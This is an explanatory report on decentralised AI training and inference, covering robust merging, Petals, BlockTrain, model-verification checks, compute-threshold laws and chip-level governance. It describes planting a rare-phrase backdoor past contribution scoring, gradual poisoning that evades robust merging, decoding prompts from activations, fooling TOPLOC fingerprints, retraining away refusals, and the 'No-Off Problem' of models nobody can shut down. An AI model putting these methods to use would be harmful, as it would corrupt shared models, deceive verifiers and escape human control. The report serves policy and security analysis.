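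No one had announced a clearly larger run by early October 2026, but two smaller ones made it easier to take part. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), which advocates this approach, reports that Pluralis Research ran a model of 8 billion parameters in June on thousands of mixed chips, some of them in gaming computers. According to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a Bittensor team called Chutes announced another 8-billion-parameter run in late September, on gaming cards, for a reported $6,500. At an assumed two dollars per chip per hour, that sum would have rented INTELLECT-1's 112 chips for 29 hours.

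A rival claim to the record deserves some caution. 0G Labs (2026) stated in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with technology developed alongside China Mobile. It described the research as peer-reviewed but pointed to a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review. The company also said it would retrain the model in public and release everything, but no finished retrain or independent check has come to light. In any case, the size of the run is hard to judge from a parameter count without a token count.

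### Keeping bad contributions out

Plain averaging gives every contributor the power to ruin a merge. Suppose that 20 workers each send a change for one parameter, and 19 send +1 while one sends −100. The mean is

(19 × 1 − 100) / 20 = −4.05

so the parameter moves the wrong way, and four times as far as the honest workers wanted to move it the right way. The median, the middle value when all 20 stand in order, is +1, and it would still be +1 if the bad worker had sent minus a million. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, cites a proof that no method of simply adding up weighted contributions can withstand such a worker, because there's no limit to what it can send. Robust merging is the general name for methods that discard or shrink the outliers.

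Covenant-72B still averaged the workers' changes, but first scaled each worker's whole list of changes relative to the median length. In the example, the median length is 1, so −100 shrinks to −1 and the mean becomes 0.9, a tenth less than it would be without the bad worker. Taking the median of each parameter separately would not have suited this run because each worker sends only one in 64 of its changes. For most parameters, most workers would have sent nothing, so the median would be zero.

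Shrinking a contribution doesn't reveal whether it is any good, so Covenant-72B also used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program known as the validator does the following in each round:

1. It checks that every participant is active and has the current version of the model.
2. For some participants, it measures the model's loss on a little text, applies that participant's changes and measures again. A larger drop earns a higher score.
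3. It compares the drop on text assigned to that participant with the drop on other text. If the changes help more with the other text, the participant probably copied somebody else's work, and the score is negative.
4. It adds the results to a running ranking and admits at most 20 contributions to the merge.

In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted. The limit of 20 explains some of the exclusions, but other submissions apparently failed the checks, since the places would usually have been full if everyone had passed. In INTELLECT-2, contributors could have picked easy problems and collected rewards for solving them. To prevent this, the software derived each worker's problems from its address, the round and the number of files it had already submitted, and validators could repeat the calculation. Validators also checked that the worker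 had run the right model.

These measures catch broken machines, idlers, copyists and crude saboteurs, but they do much less against a patient attacker. According to Long, published attacks have made models trained with robust merging effectively useless, even where training was mathematically guaranteed to converge. Such attacks generally keep each harmful change within the normal range of honest ones, so it doesn't look like an outlier, and let the harm build up over many rounds. Attackers who act together are even more effective. If 11 of the 20 workers in the example sent −100, the median would also be −100.

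Contribution scoring can miss a backdoor because it measures the model's overall improvement, using its loss on small samples of ordinary text. An attacker could submit an update that improves the model but also teaches it to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, which the validator's samples would almost certainly not contain. There is no sign that this happened to any of the three models, but a good score would not rule it out.

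### Who could stop these runs

All three runs had somebody in charge. Prime Intellect decided who could join INTELLECT-1 and when to go back to a saved copy. INTELLECT-2 depended on its central cluster for every update, so switching off that cluster would have ended the run. Covenant AI chose the training text, design and settings for Covenant-72B. When the model stopped improving late in the run, the team reduced the size of each merge step by about a third. Participants in Covenant-72B could come and go without permission, but they had no say over what they were training. The run would have halted if the validator had stopped selecting their work.

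Outsiders could also see far more than a company normally shows them. Prime Intellect let anyone follow INTELLECT-1 on a public dashboard, and both organisers published their models. They also released intermediate versions of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, so researchers can test what those models could do at several stages of training. The people behind the machines are harder to identify. Lidin and colleagues could count only blockchain registrations, which can change hands, so they give their figure of 70 as a minimum.

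A dispute in April 2026 raised the question of who controlled Bittensor, the network used to train Covenant-72B. Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, called it "decentralisation theatre" ("Dezentralisierungstheater"). BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that the company accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off token payments to the company's subnets, taking away its moderation rights and visibly selling tokens to put pressure on it. Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations when the article appeared. If they are true, one man could cut off a training run's funding, although no participant had elected him and no regulator had appointed him. That power might be useful in an emergency, but accountable control would be better.

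### The No-Off Problem

Long wants to remove that kind of dependence. He works for Pluralis Research, which builds decentralised training systems, so he has an interest in the outcome. In his proposal, Protocol Learning, contributors receive shares in a model in proportion to the computing they supply, and the shares entitle them to use it or sell access. The shares would be worthless if anyone could copy the model, so each machine holds only a piece, and assembling the whole must cost any group at least as much as training a new model. Nobody had built such a system when he wrote. The INTELLECT models and Covenant-72B don't meet his condition on copying, because anyone can download them.

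This design creates a danger that Long calls the No-Off Problem. A company can cut the power to its servers, but a Protocol Learning model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, the owners would have to withdraw at about the same time and give up their income, and newcomers would have to refuse to take their places. Long also considers whether a capable model could persuade people to add more machines. He regards the No-Off Problem as the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

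How serious it would be depends partly on how the network checks work. One option Long discusses is to have contributors put down a deposit, check only some of their work, and destroy the deposit of anyone who cheated. Let *c* be the cost of doing a piece of work honestly, *r* the payment, *D* the deposit and *p* the chance of a check. A cheat saves *c* but stands to lose both the payment and the deposit, so honesty pays if

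*c* < *p* × (*r* + *D*)

If the work costs $1, pays $1.20 and has a 5% chance of being checked, the deposit has to exceed $18.80. This deters people who want to make money, but not a government that is willing to lose it. Long suggests that outsiders could halt a dangerous run by repeatedly rejoining and deliberately sending bad work. If checking became cheap and nearly perfect, this would no longer work, and there would be little way to stop the run except physically cutting the network's connections.

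Long still concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall risk, mainly because it disperses power. He imagines schools everywhere relying on AI tutors built on a handful of models, which would let a few companies shape how pupils see the world. Shared ownership would give smaller firms and countries a say in the design. Jaghouar and colleagues make a similar case for INTELLECT-1. BTC-ECHO reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big companies take part.

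Long's claim is partly right but overstated. Much of the benefit comes from publishing a model, which Meta did with LLaMA-2 after training it in its own data centres. Decentralised training would let outsiders keep making open models if companies stopped releasing theirs, but that isn't worth much while the outsiders' models are so far behind. Moreover, Protocol Learning allocates shares in proportion to computing power, and Long points out that owners of large data centres could join. A company that contributed 60% of the chips would receive 60% of the shares.

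He also expects the race between companies to ease once pooled computing power exceeds that of any single company. His evidence is that Bitcoin's machines drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. But Bitcoin's machines can't train models. Epoch AI values them at $30 billion, which one large company can spend and which would buy only about one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity.

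Long writes that public data and a public design remove the whole risk of hidden, poisoned behaviour, which contradicts his own account of attacks. Publishing the data and design would expose a company that had deliberately trained a bias into its model. In a network of strangers, though, it would not expose a contributor who poisoned the model by departing from the published recipe.

Long's argument about misuse is stronger. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and a model that nobody can copy would prevent that. The network's members would have to agree to any change, but they would also be the people who earn money from the model. Long doesn't say who would compensate an injured outsider or obey a court's order to withdraw the model. Covenant-72B at least has a company that made the decisions and put its name on the result.

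His conclusion depends on these benefits outweighing the No-Off Problem, but he gives no reason to think they do. A network large enough to weaken the big companies' control of AI would also be training models powerful enough for the lack of an off-switch to matter. For now the runs are small and their organisers can end them, but that may change. Someone could have stopped INTELLECT-2 at its central servers, which Jaghouar and colleagues describe as potential single points of failure and plan to replace with a peer-to-peer network.

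## Running one model in pieces on strangers' machines: Petals and BlockTrain

Each contributor to INTELLECT-2 ran a complete model, which takes more memory than most people's computers have. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, takes up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Owners of gaming computers can run a model that large only if each computer holds part of it. BLOOM would need 44 computers with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each, or 22 if each parameter takes one byte. Petals was the first widely used system for splitting a model across computers over the internet.

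### How a request travels

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) splits the model between its layers. Each volunteer's computer, called a server, holds several consecutive layers. The user's computer, called the client, holds only the table that converts tokens to lists of numbers and back.

1. The client finds a chain of nearby servers that together hold every layer.
2. It turns the user's text into numbers and sends them to the first server.
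3. Each server runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the next.
4. The client receives the last activations, calculates how likely each possible next token is, and picks one.
5. The new token goes through the same chain. The servers have kept their results for the earlier tokens, so only a few kilobytes travel this time.

If a server disappears, the client finds another server with the same layers and sends it everything the lost one had received. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, tested this on a smaller model by making 1% of transmissions fail. Their method produced 2.17 tokens a second over a run of 1,024 tokens. A version that restarted after every failure hadn't finished after an hour.

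BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens a second on 14 real servers in Europe and North America. One computer with a single chip, swapping layers in and out of ordinary memory, could produce at most 0.18. Three data-centre chips in one machine produced 2.46. Pooling therefore helps people who don't have the hardware, but it is slower than owning it.

### What the delay rules out

Suppose that eight machines form a loop, counting the user's own, and a message takes 50 milliseconds from each to the next. Every token has to go all the way round:

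8 × 0.05 s = 0.4 s

That delay doesn't include computing time, so even infinitely fast chips would produce at most 2.5 tokens a second. Network delay alone would take over three minutes for a 500-token answer, and more than two hours for a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers.

The Petals measurements fit this calculation. With three servers and a client, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) took 0.44 seconds per token on a fast network and 0.64 seconds when the team added a delay of 50 milliseconds each way. The extra 0.2 seconds matches the expected delay from four crossings. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no measurable difference on short texts.

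Jobs that involve many texts at once slow down much less. All the tokens of an existing text can go through the chain together, so sorting a document by topic takes one trip instead of hundreds. The 14 real servers processed 179 tokens a second when reading 64 texts at a time, over 200 times their rate for writing a single reply. Such a network would suit sorting documents or translating a large archive overnight. It is just fast enough for a typed conversation, but too slow for live speech and, in practice, for an agent that must finish each of several hundred steps before it starts the next.

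### BlockTrain: a whole passage in one trip

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid the delay by sending a whole passage through the chain at once. Their company, Spheroid Labs, published the design in June 2026. BlockTrain also gives each group of layers, or block, its own training task, which replaces the single backward pass through the whole model. The software adds random noise to a numerical form of the correct text, then trains the block to recover the text from the noisy version and the context. Some blocks train on heavy noise and others on light noise, so different machines can train them separately.

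To write, the system starts with pure noise in place of the passage and sends it through the blocks once. Each block removes some of the noise. Toth and Oprisa timed this on three machines at distant sites:

| Parameters | Tokens in the passage | Time for the passage | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 billion | 64 | 0.25 s | 261 |
| 0.63 billion | 128 | 0.34 s | 377 |
| 10.1 billion | 128 | 0.38 s | 335 |
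| 51.0 billion | 32 | 1.31 s | 24 |
| 68.0 billion | 16 | 1.94 s | 8.3 |
| 75.8 billion | 8 | 1.80 s | 4.5 |

A conventional model of comparable shape, split over the same machines, generated about 2.8 tokens a second. At that rate, 128 tokens take about 45 seconds.

However, the models in these timing tests had random parameters, so their output was gibberish. The timings are still informative, because random numbers take as long to multiply as trained ones, but they don't show that a large model can write well in a single trip. Doing so is hard because later words depend on which earlier words the model has chosen, and one trip leaves little chance to make them agree.

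The model Toth and Oprisa trained was tiny, with about 40 million parameters judging by its dimensions, and it predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time. Its loss was 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for conventional training, but that BlockTrain run used a single chip. A run on six chips in one machine reached 1.385, and a shorter run with a larger model on three machines over the public internet reached 1.811. BlockTrain is a promising answer to the delay, but it has not yet produced a useful model.

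### What each machine can read

A Petals server receives activations, not the words of the prompt. Borzunov and colleagues warned from the start that servers running the first layers could work out the words from those activations. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) measured how well this works on their own Petals network, with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*.

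The attacker runs one server and also uses the network as an ordinary customer. They send text through the network, record the activations that reach their server for each token, and train a small program to identify tokens from activations. The program can then decode other people's activations. The attack works because each activation depends mainly on the latest token and only weakly on the ones before it.

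When the attacker had plenty of sample text similar to the victim's, the program recovered over 90% of tokens at every layer tested. With dissimilar sample text, on the two newest models, it recovered 81% to 97% of prompts containing invented personal details. The weakest attacker, with no sample text and a small budget, recovered 87% of tokens from the second layer of Llama 3.2, 51% from the tenth and 13% from the last activations. The queries for that attack would cost well under a dollar at commercial prices. Victims can't detect the attack, because the attacker only reads what the server receives anyway.

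Keeping the early layers on one's own computer therefore helps against a weak attacker but not much against a determined one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that no two texts give the same activations at the last layer, so those activations still contain all the information in the text. The paper's recovery method requires the model's parameters, but anyone can download those for an open model.

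The known defences are hardly usable. Luo and colleagues cite an encryption method that takes 14 minutes per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried adding noise, which cut the attacker's success to about 5% to 7% but turned the model's output into nonsense. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private network.

A company that promised "no machine ever sees your conversation" could be literally correct and still mislead customers about their privacy. It is safer to assume that any server in the chain can read the prompt. BlockTrain may be less private still, since its published equations give every block the context as a direct input, apparently in a form that is trivial to turn back into text. Toth and Oprisa leave security to a separate paper.

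### Checking that a stranger ran the right model

The user also needs to know that the servers ran the promised model. A stranger might save money with a smaller one, or, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out, substitute a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe the check that INTELLECT-2 used:

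1. After every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint.
2. The provider sends the fingerprints along with the answer.
3. A checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the promised model and compares the activations.

Because the checker already has the whole answer, it can process it all in one pass. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer.

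Different chips round numbers differently, so fingerprints from honest runs seldom match exactly. The checker compares the rough size of each of the 128 numbers and allows up to 38 mismatches, with further limits on the finer digits. Honest runs on several kinds of chip and software gave at most 28 mismatches. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos gave at least 67, and runs with a different model gave at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed cheats in these tests. Making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof of a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to produce and 18 to verify.

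Spot checks are enough here too. If a checker samples 5% of the answers at random, a provider who cheats on 100 answers has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of going undetected.

A serious loophole is that a provider can let a small model write the answer, run the large model over it once, and take the fingerprints from that run. The answer then passes the check even though the promised model wrote none of it. Ong and colleagues also expect slight retraining to be hard to detect, so light retraining that removes a model's refusals could go unnoticed.

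TOPLOC needs the provider's cooperation, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes. Other tests use only the replies, but they make more mistakes. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of up to 6.9%. *CertClaim* (2026), which tests coding services, reports catching every substitute in most settings while wrongly flagging between 0% and 7.1% of honest services. Some earlier methods wrongly flagged more than half. When cheating is rare, even a 7.1% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged providers are honest. If 20 providers in 1,000 cheat, a test with that rate would catch the 20 but also flag about 70 honest ones, so a network shouldn't confiscate anyone's deposit based on one result.

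Splitting the model makes checking harder again, because a bad fingerprint at the end of a chain of eight servers doesn't reveal which of them cheated. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method that is meant for commercial services but would suit a chain better than fingerprints do. The provider records the activations that enter and leave each block, and the client recomputes one block inside sealed hardware. A client who checked one of the eight servers at random on each request would have a better than 99% chance of checking a given cheating server within 35 requests.

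### A model that nobody holds

Dividing a model into pieces doesn't by itself protect it from theft. Anyone can download BLOOM, so there is nothing to steal. Suppose instead that the model is secret, and that the network gives every newcomer a readable copy of one of its eight pieces, chosen at random. A thief who keeps registering new machines needs on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

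registrations to collect all eight. The models that Long wants, which nobody could copy, would need much stronger protection, and he leaves the technical details to later work. His condition also rules out TOPLOC in its present form, because the checker needs a complete copy. Checking one block at a time in sealed hardware might get round this.

If somebody did build such a model, it would be harder to steal. A company's data centre holds the complete model, so one corrupt employee or break-in can release it, and nobody can undo the release. If the model were split into protected pieces, the same thief would get only one useless fragment. The members could also still correct the model after finding a fault, whereas the developer of an openly published model can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. Long's case for dispersing power would apply as well.

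The argument against this arrangement is that someone needs to be able to refuse dangerous uses of a model. A company that runs its own model can screen requests, ban a user who is trying to make a weapon, and withdraw the model within hours if it turns out to be dangerous. In Petals, the user's computer starts and finishes the calculation, and the servers only do the arithmetic in between. A server's owner could decode the activations, as the attacker in Luo and colleagues' experiment did, and refuse a dangerous request. But the user's software would treat the refusal as a server failure and switch to another server with the same layers. To block the request, everyone who hosts a particular piece of the model would have to refuse it.

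Withdrawing the model is difficult for the same reason. If every server holding a particular piece left, other Petals servers would automatically switch to serving the missing layers. This is a milder form of Long's No-Off Problem.

Petals also lets users train small additions to the model. The additions stay on the user's computer, while the servers calculate the gradients and leave their own layers unchanged. A user could therefore train the model to stop refusing requests without having its full weights. Long's claim that people can't maliciously retrain a model they can't extract holds only if the network gives users only finished text, not activations or gradients.

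A company can already refuse requests and withdraw access, though imperfectly, while the protection against theft is still a proposal. That favours keeping an operator for a model capable of serious harm. A network that gave out only finished text would need a trusted machine or set of rules to control the last step, which would also be a natural place to refuse requests. The network would therefore have to restore part of the operator's role to fulfil the promise about retraining.

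## Laws and treaty proposals that count computing power, when the computing is spread out

An operator who can refuse requests can also be held legally responsible. But regulators must first decide which models need rules, and nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. Legislators in Europe and the United States therefore rely on compute thresholds, which are easiest to check when training happens in one large building.

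### Why regulators count operations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the case for regulating computing power, which rests on three properties. Computing is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can block sales of advanced chips to particular buyers. It is quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or count.

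There are also few parties to watch. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own data centres able to train a leading model, even counting several sites together.

Spreading a run over many sites mainly makes it harder to detect. The chips still have to come from the same few factories, and the operations still add up to the same total.

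### The thresholds, and who has to obey them

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Under the current text of *Article 51*, on the AI Act Service Desk's site, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The count is cumulative. It includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, according to Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

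California's threshold is ten times higher. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute does not require permission to train, but frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

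New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and revenue test but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers changed the definition of large developers from one based on computing power to one based on revenue, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

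None of these three laws uses its threshold to place duties on the machines' owners. A 2023 US executive order did, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman describes, would also do so, with a far lower threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Provider of the model | In force |
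| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | Developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ training operations | Developer | From January 2027 |
| US order, models | 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developer | Revoked |
| US order, clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second at one cluster | Owner or host of the machines | Revoked |
| Scher and colleagues, models | Monitoring from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Developer | Proposal |
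| Scher and colleagues, clusters | More than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Owner of the machines | Proposal |

### The same run at one site and at ten

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the company needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, an assumed figure that includes cooling, a single site with all 32,000 chips would need 45 megawatts, about as much as 36,000 households use. If the chips are split evenly across ten sites, each site has 3,200 chips, draws 4.5 megawatts and does 10²⁵ operations.

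California, New York and the EU count the computing used to train a model, wherever the machines are, so the company can't lawfully avoid the threshold by splitting the run. But splitting it removes the single large site that might have prompted questions, and the owner of a rented site sees only a tenth of the work.

A duty on machine owners would help only if its limit were low enough. An H100 chip can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 32,000 of them can do about 3.2 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of the limit in the revoked US order. That order would not have covered the company even if all the chips had been at one site. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, each of the ten sites would be at 200 times the limit.

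At present, regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own figure for computing power. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on that figure. The California statute helps somewhat because it protects employees who report violations and directs officials, when they review its definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

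A harder question is who counts as the developer in decentralised training. Covenant AI chose the data and design for Covenant-72B, so it would probably have been the frontier developer if its run had been about 200 times larger. If a network had no organiser, each contributor could truthfully say that it had supplied far less than 10²⁶ operations. A small company running a project on other people's machines could also cross the computing threshold but escape the heavier duties under the revenue test, because the contributors' revenue counts only if they and the company are under common control.

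### What dispersal weakens and what survives

Kryś and colleagues call the deliberate splitting of a run "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Cloud companies could look for it by comparing how much data their customers' machines exchange and with which addresses, but they would have to share information with competitors. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would also help. Kryś and colleagues think work on both measures is moving too slowly.

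They also expect decentralised training to spread advanced abilities to more people, particularly if companies stop publishing their models. They argue that it could also make models harder to shut down. A published model can't be recalled, but using it on a large scale still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres that the authorities can find. A peer-to-peer network that ran the model as well as training it would remove that remaining point of control. Petals was an early, slow version of such a network.

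Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to restrict decentralised projects if these stay well behind the leading companies and defences improve in time. They also think decentralised training could benefit international cooperation, since hospitals or governments could help to train a model without sending their data abroad.

In the analysis by Kryś and colleagues, export controls remain useful because the new methods reduce the traffic between chips, not the number of chips. Large companies can also adopt any method the volunteers invent. The researchers suggest basing export rules more on memory speed and the links between chips inside a server, which matter even when the connections between sites are slow.

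### What the simulation of multi-site training implies

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants strict limits on AI development, built a simulator to estimate how large a dispersed training run could get, which Kryś and colleagues did not do. It models sites that each stay below the 16-chip level proposed by Scher and colleagues, the strictest limit in the literature, with ordinary internet connections between sites and up to two years for training.

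The simulator discounts the raw number of operations twice:

equivalent computing = operations performed × efficiency

quality-adjusted computing = equivalent computing × fit

Efficiency falls as more sites train separate copies, because the copies diverge. Fit falls when small sites don't have enough memory for a model large enough to suit the amount of training it gets. For a run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations, efficiency is 0.39 and fit is 0.21. The developer would have to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to get a model only as good as one site could produce with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and a suitable model size. Rahman considers the discount for fit too large in moderate cases, since developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

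| Equivalent training computing | Estimated cost of hardware | Multiple of the largest real decentralised run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 21 |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 208 |

The estimate for 10²⁴ is fairly credible, because Covenant-72B had already reached about half of that. The others depend much more on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words or word-parts of good text and never needs to repeat any. It is therefore plausible but untested that dispersed training can pass 10²⁵, and the figures near 10²⁶ are rough.

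The result means that regulators who set a threshold for models also need a register of machines, with a very low limit for registration. Rahman recommends that the register also count memory, which determines how large a model a site can train. Existing proposals measure a cluster only by its speed. The recommended limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100 chips, though a later passage describes only clusters of 4,000 gigabytes or more as covered. Rahman estimates that the 1,280-gigabyte limit would raise the cost of an unregistered 10²⁵ run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

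Rahman says this would place little burden on ordinary users, because a standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory. That is true of H100 servers, but a server with eight B200 chips, the kind Covenant-72B's contributors used, has about 1,440 gigabytes. The register would soon cover many universities and small firms unless officials raised the limit as chips improved, and a higher limit would let larger sites go unregistered.

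Registration would make secret runs bigger operations, with more purchases to trace and more people who might report them, though such runs would still be possible. Rahman therefore recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and inspecting sites at short notice, which the United States and Russia each allowed under their nuclear treaty. Inspectors would have to visit all of a suspected network's sites at the same time, because a run like Google's continues when it loses a site.

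### Whether dispersed computing can be governed at all

In the most sceptical view Ansari reports, Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. He considers that unrealistic at best. Others criticise fixed thresholds because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, a rate Rahman cites, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss an equally capable model.

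Heim and Pilz reply in Transformer that spreading out the computing changes the number of buildings far more than the number of owners. Governments can track the chip purchases of about a dozen companies, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing. The chips in the ten-site example would cost $800 million at $25,000 each, wherever they were installed. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable for ordinary computers to train a leading model together.

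Heim and Pilz expected in this reply that smaller sites would need large, conspicuous fibre-optic projects, which now looks dated. When they wrote, the largest model trained across dispersed sites had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B had seven times as many and was trained over internet connections, and in simulation Google's system needed less than one gigabit per second between data centres. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between sites, could make dispersed training harder to monitor, and INTELLECT-2 was an early example of this kind of training.

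The argument from cost and chip supply is stronger. It applies to the leading models, which Epoch AI still thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to catch up with this decade. But the legal thresholds are fixed, while the leading models keep growing. If the computing used in the largest decentralised run grew fivefold a year, starting from Covenant-72B, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029, still well behind the frontier. Mueller's conclusion is too sweeping for the most powerful models, whose developers need more chips than they could easily hide. It is more persuasive for models near today's thresholds, if those are still dangerous by the time decentralised runs reach that size.

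The EU can respond by changing its threshold, and California must review its definitions every year. Raising the thresholds would keep the rules focused on a few large companies, but it would also exempt models that are dangerous today and will be just as dangerous when more people can train them. The European Commission can avoid that problem by classifying a model by its abilities, but somebody has to find and test the model first.

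### Checks built into the chips

Some researchers propose that chips report how they are used. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working, including several that need no new chips. Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections and export controls are available now. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, but only when the customer wasn't trying to mislead it. It is less accurate when training is spread over several providers.

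Location checks are the chip-level idea closest to use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be further away than

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server, and using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would help to find chips smuggled past export controls. In the ten-site example, it would show where the chips were but not that they were training one model.

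A meter on each chip would count its operations. H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Even with accurate readings, an inspector would need to know which ones belong to the same model. Each chip in the example would record 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, but so would the chips of ten unrelated companies doing the same amount of work.

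Proof-of-training methods could provide that link. The developer saves the parameters at intervals and records which data the model trained on next, and an inspector repeats a short stretch of training to see whether it leads to the next saved version. A run over many sites would also need a record of every merge. Google's event tape makes this replay possible inside the company, but no one has proved such a method secure or tried one at the scale of a leading model.

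Limits on the links between chips look less useful. One proposal would allow chips to exchange no more than one gigabyte a second with chips outside an approved group. Rahman expects such limits to block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on, but the traffic between data centres in Google's simulation was about a tenth of a gigabyte a second, which the proposal seems to allow. Ansari cites researchers who doubt such limits for the same reason.

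Off-switches would make chips slow down or stop unless an authority kept renewing their licences. They would work on a dispersed run because the authority wouldn't need to find the sites. They would also give the country that issued the licences power over every other country's AI industry, which few governments would accept. Some proposals require a majority of governments to agree, but nobody has worked out how that would work in practice.

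Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would arrive between 2032 and 2034, and most chips already in use would still lack them. Chip-making is concentrated enough for governments to insist on these mechanisms, but Ansari expects that to last only until sometime between 2032 and 2036. New laws can't count on the mechanisms, so Ansari advises legislators to fund the research and build first on customer checks, cloud records and chip registers. Customer checks and cloud records could expose a run on rented machines if the cloud companies pooled what they know, but the authorities would need the chip register to find a run on machines that a developer owns.

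## Teams of agents on one job: Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

A register of chips can show how much computing power somebody owns, but not what a group of trained models can do with it. Companies would like dozens of agents to share a large job the way a department does. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments with groups of up to 80 agents, which tested whether such a team gets more out of the same computing power and how it can go wrong.

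All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, in which the Opus tier ranks above Sonnet, and Mythos above Opus. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own products, though most of these results are unflattering. Other developers have published little to compare them with. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson counts only one multi-agent test in the reports that developers issue with new models, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

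### Searching 15 programs for security flaws

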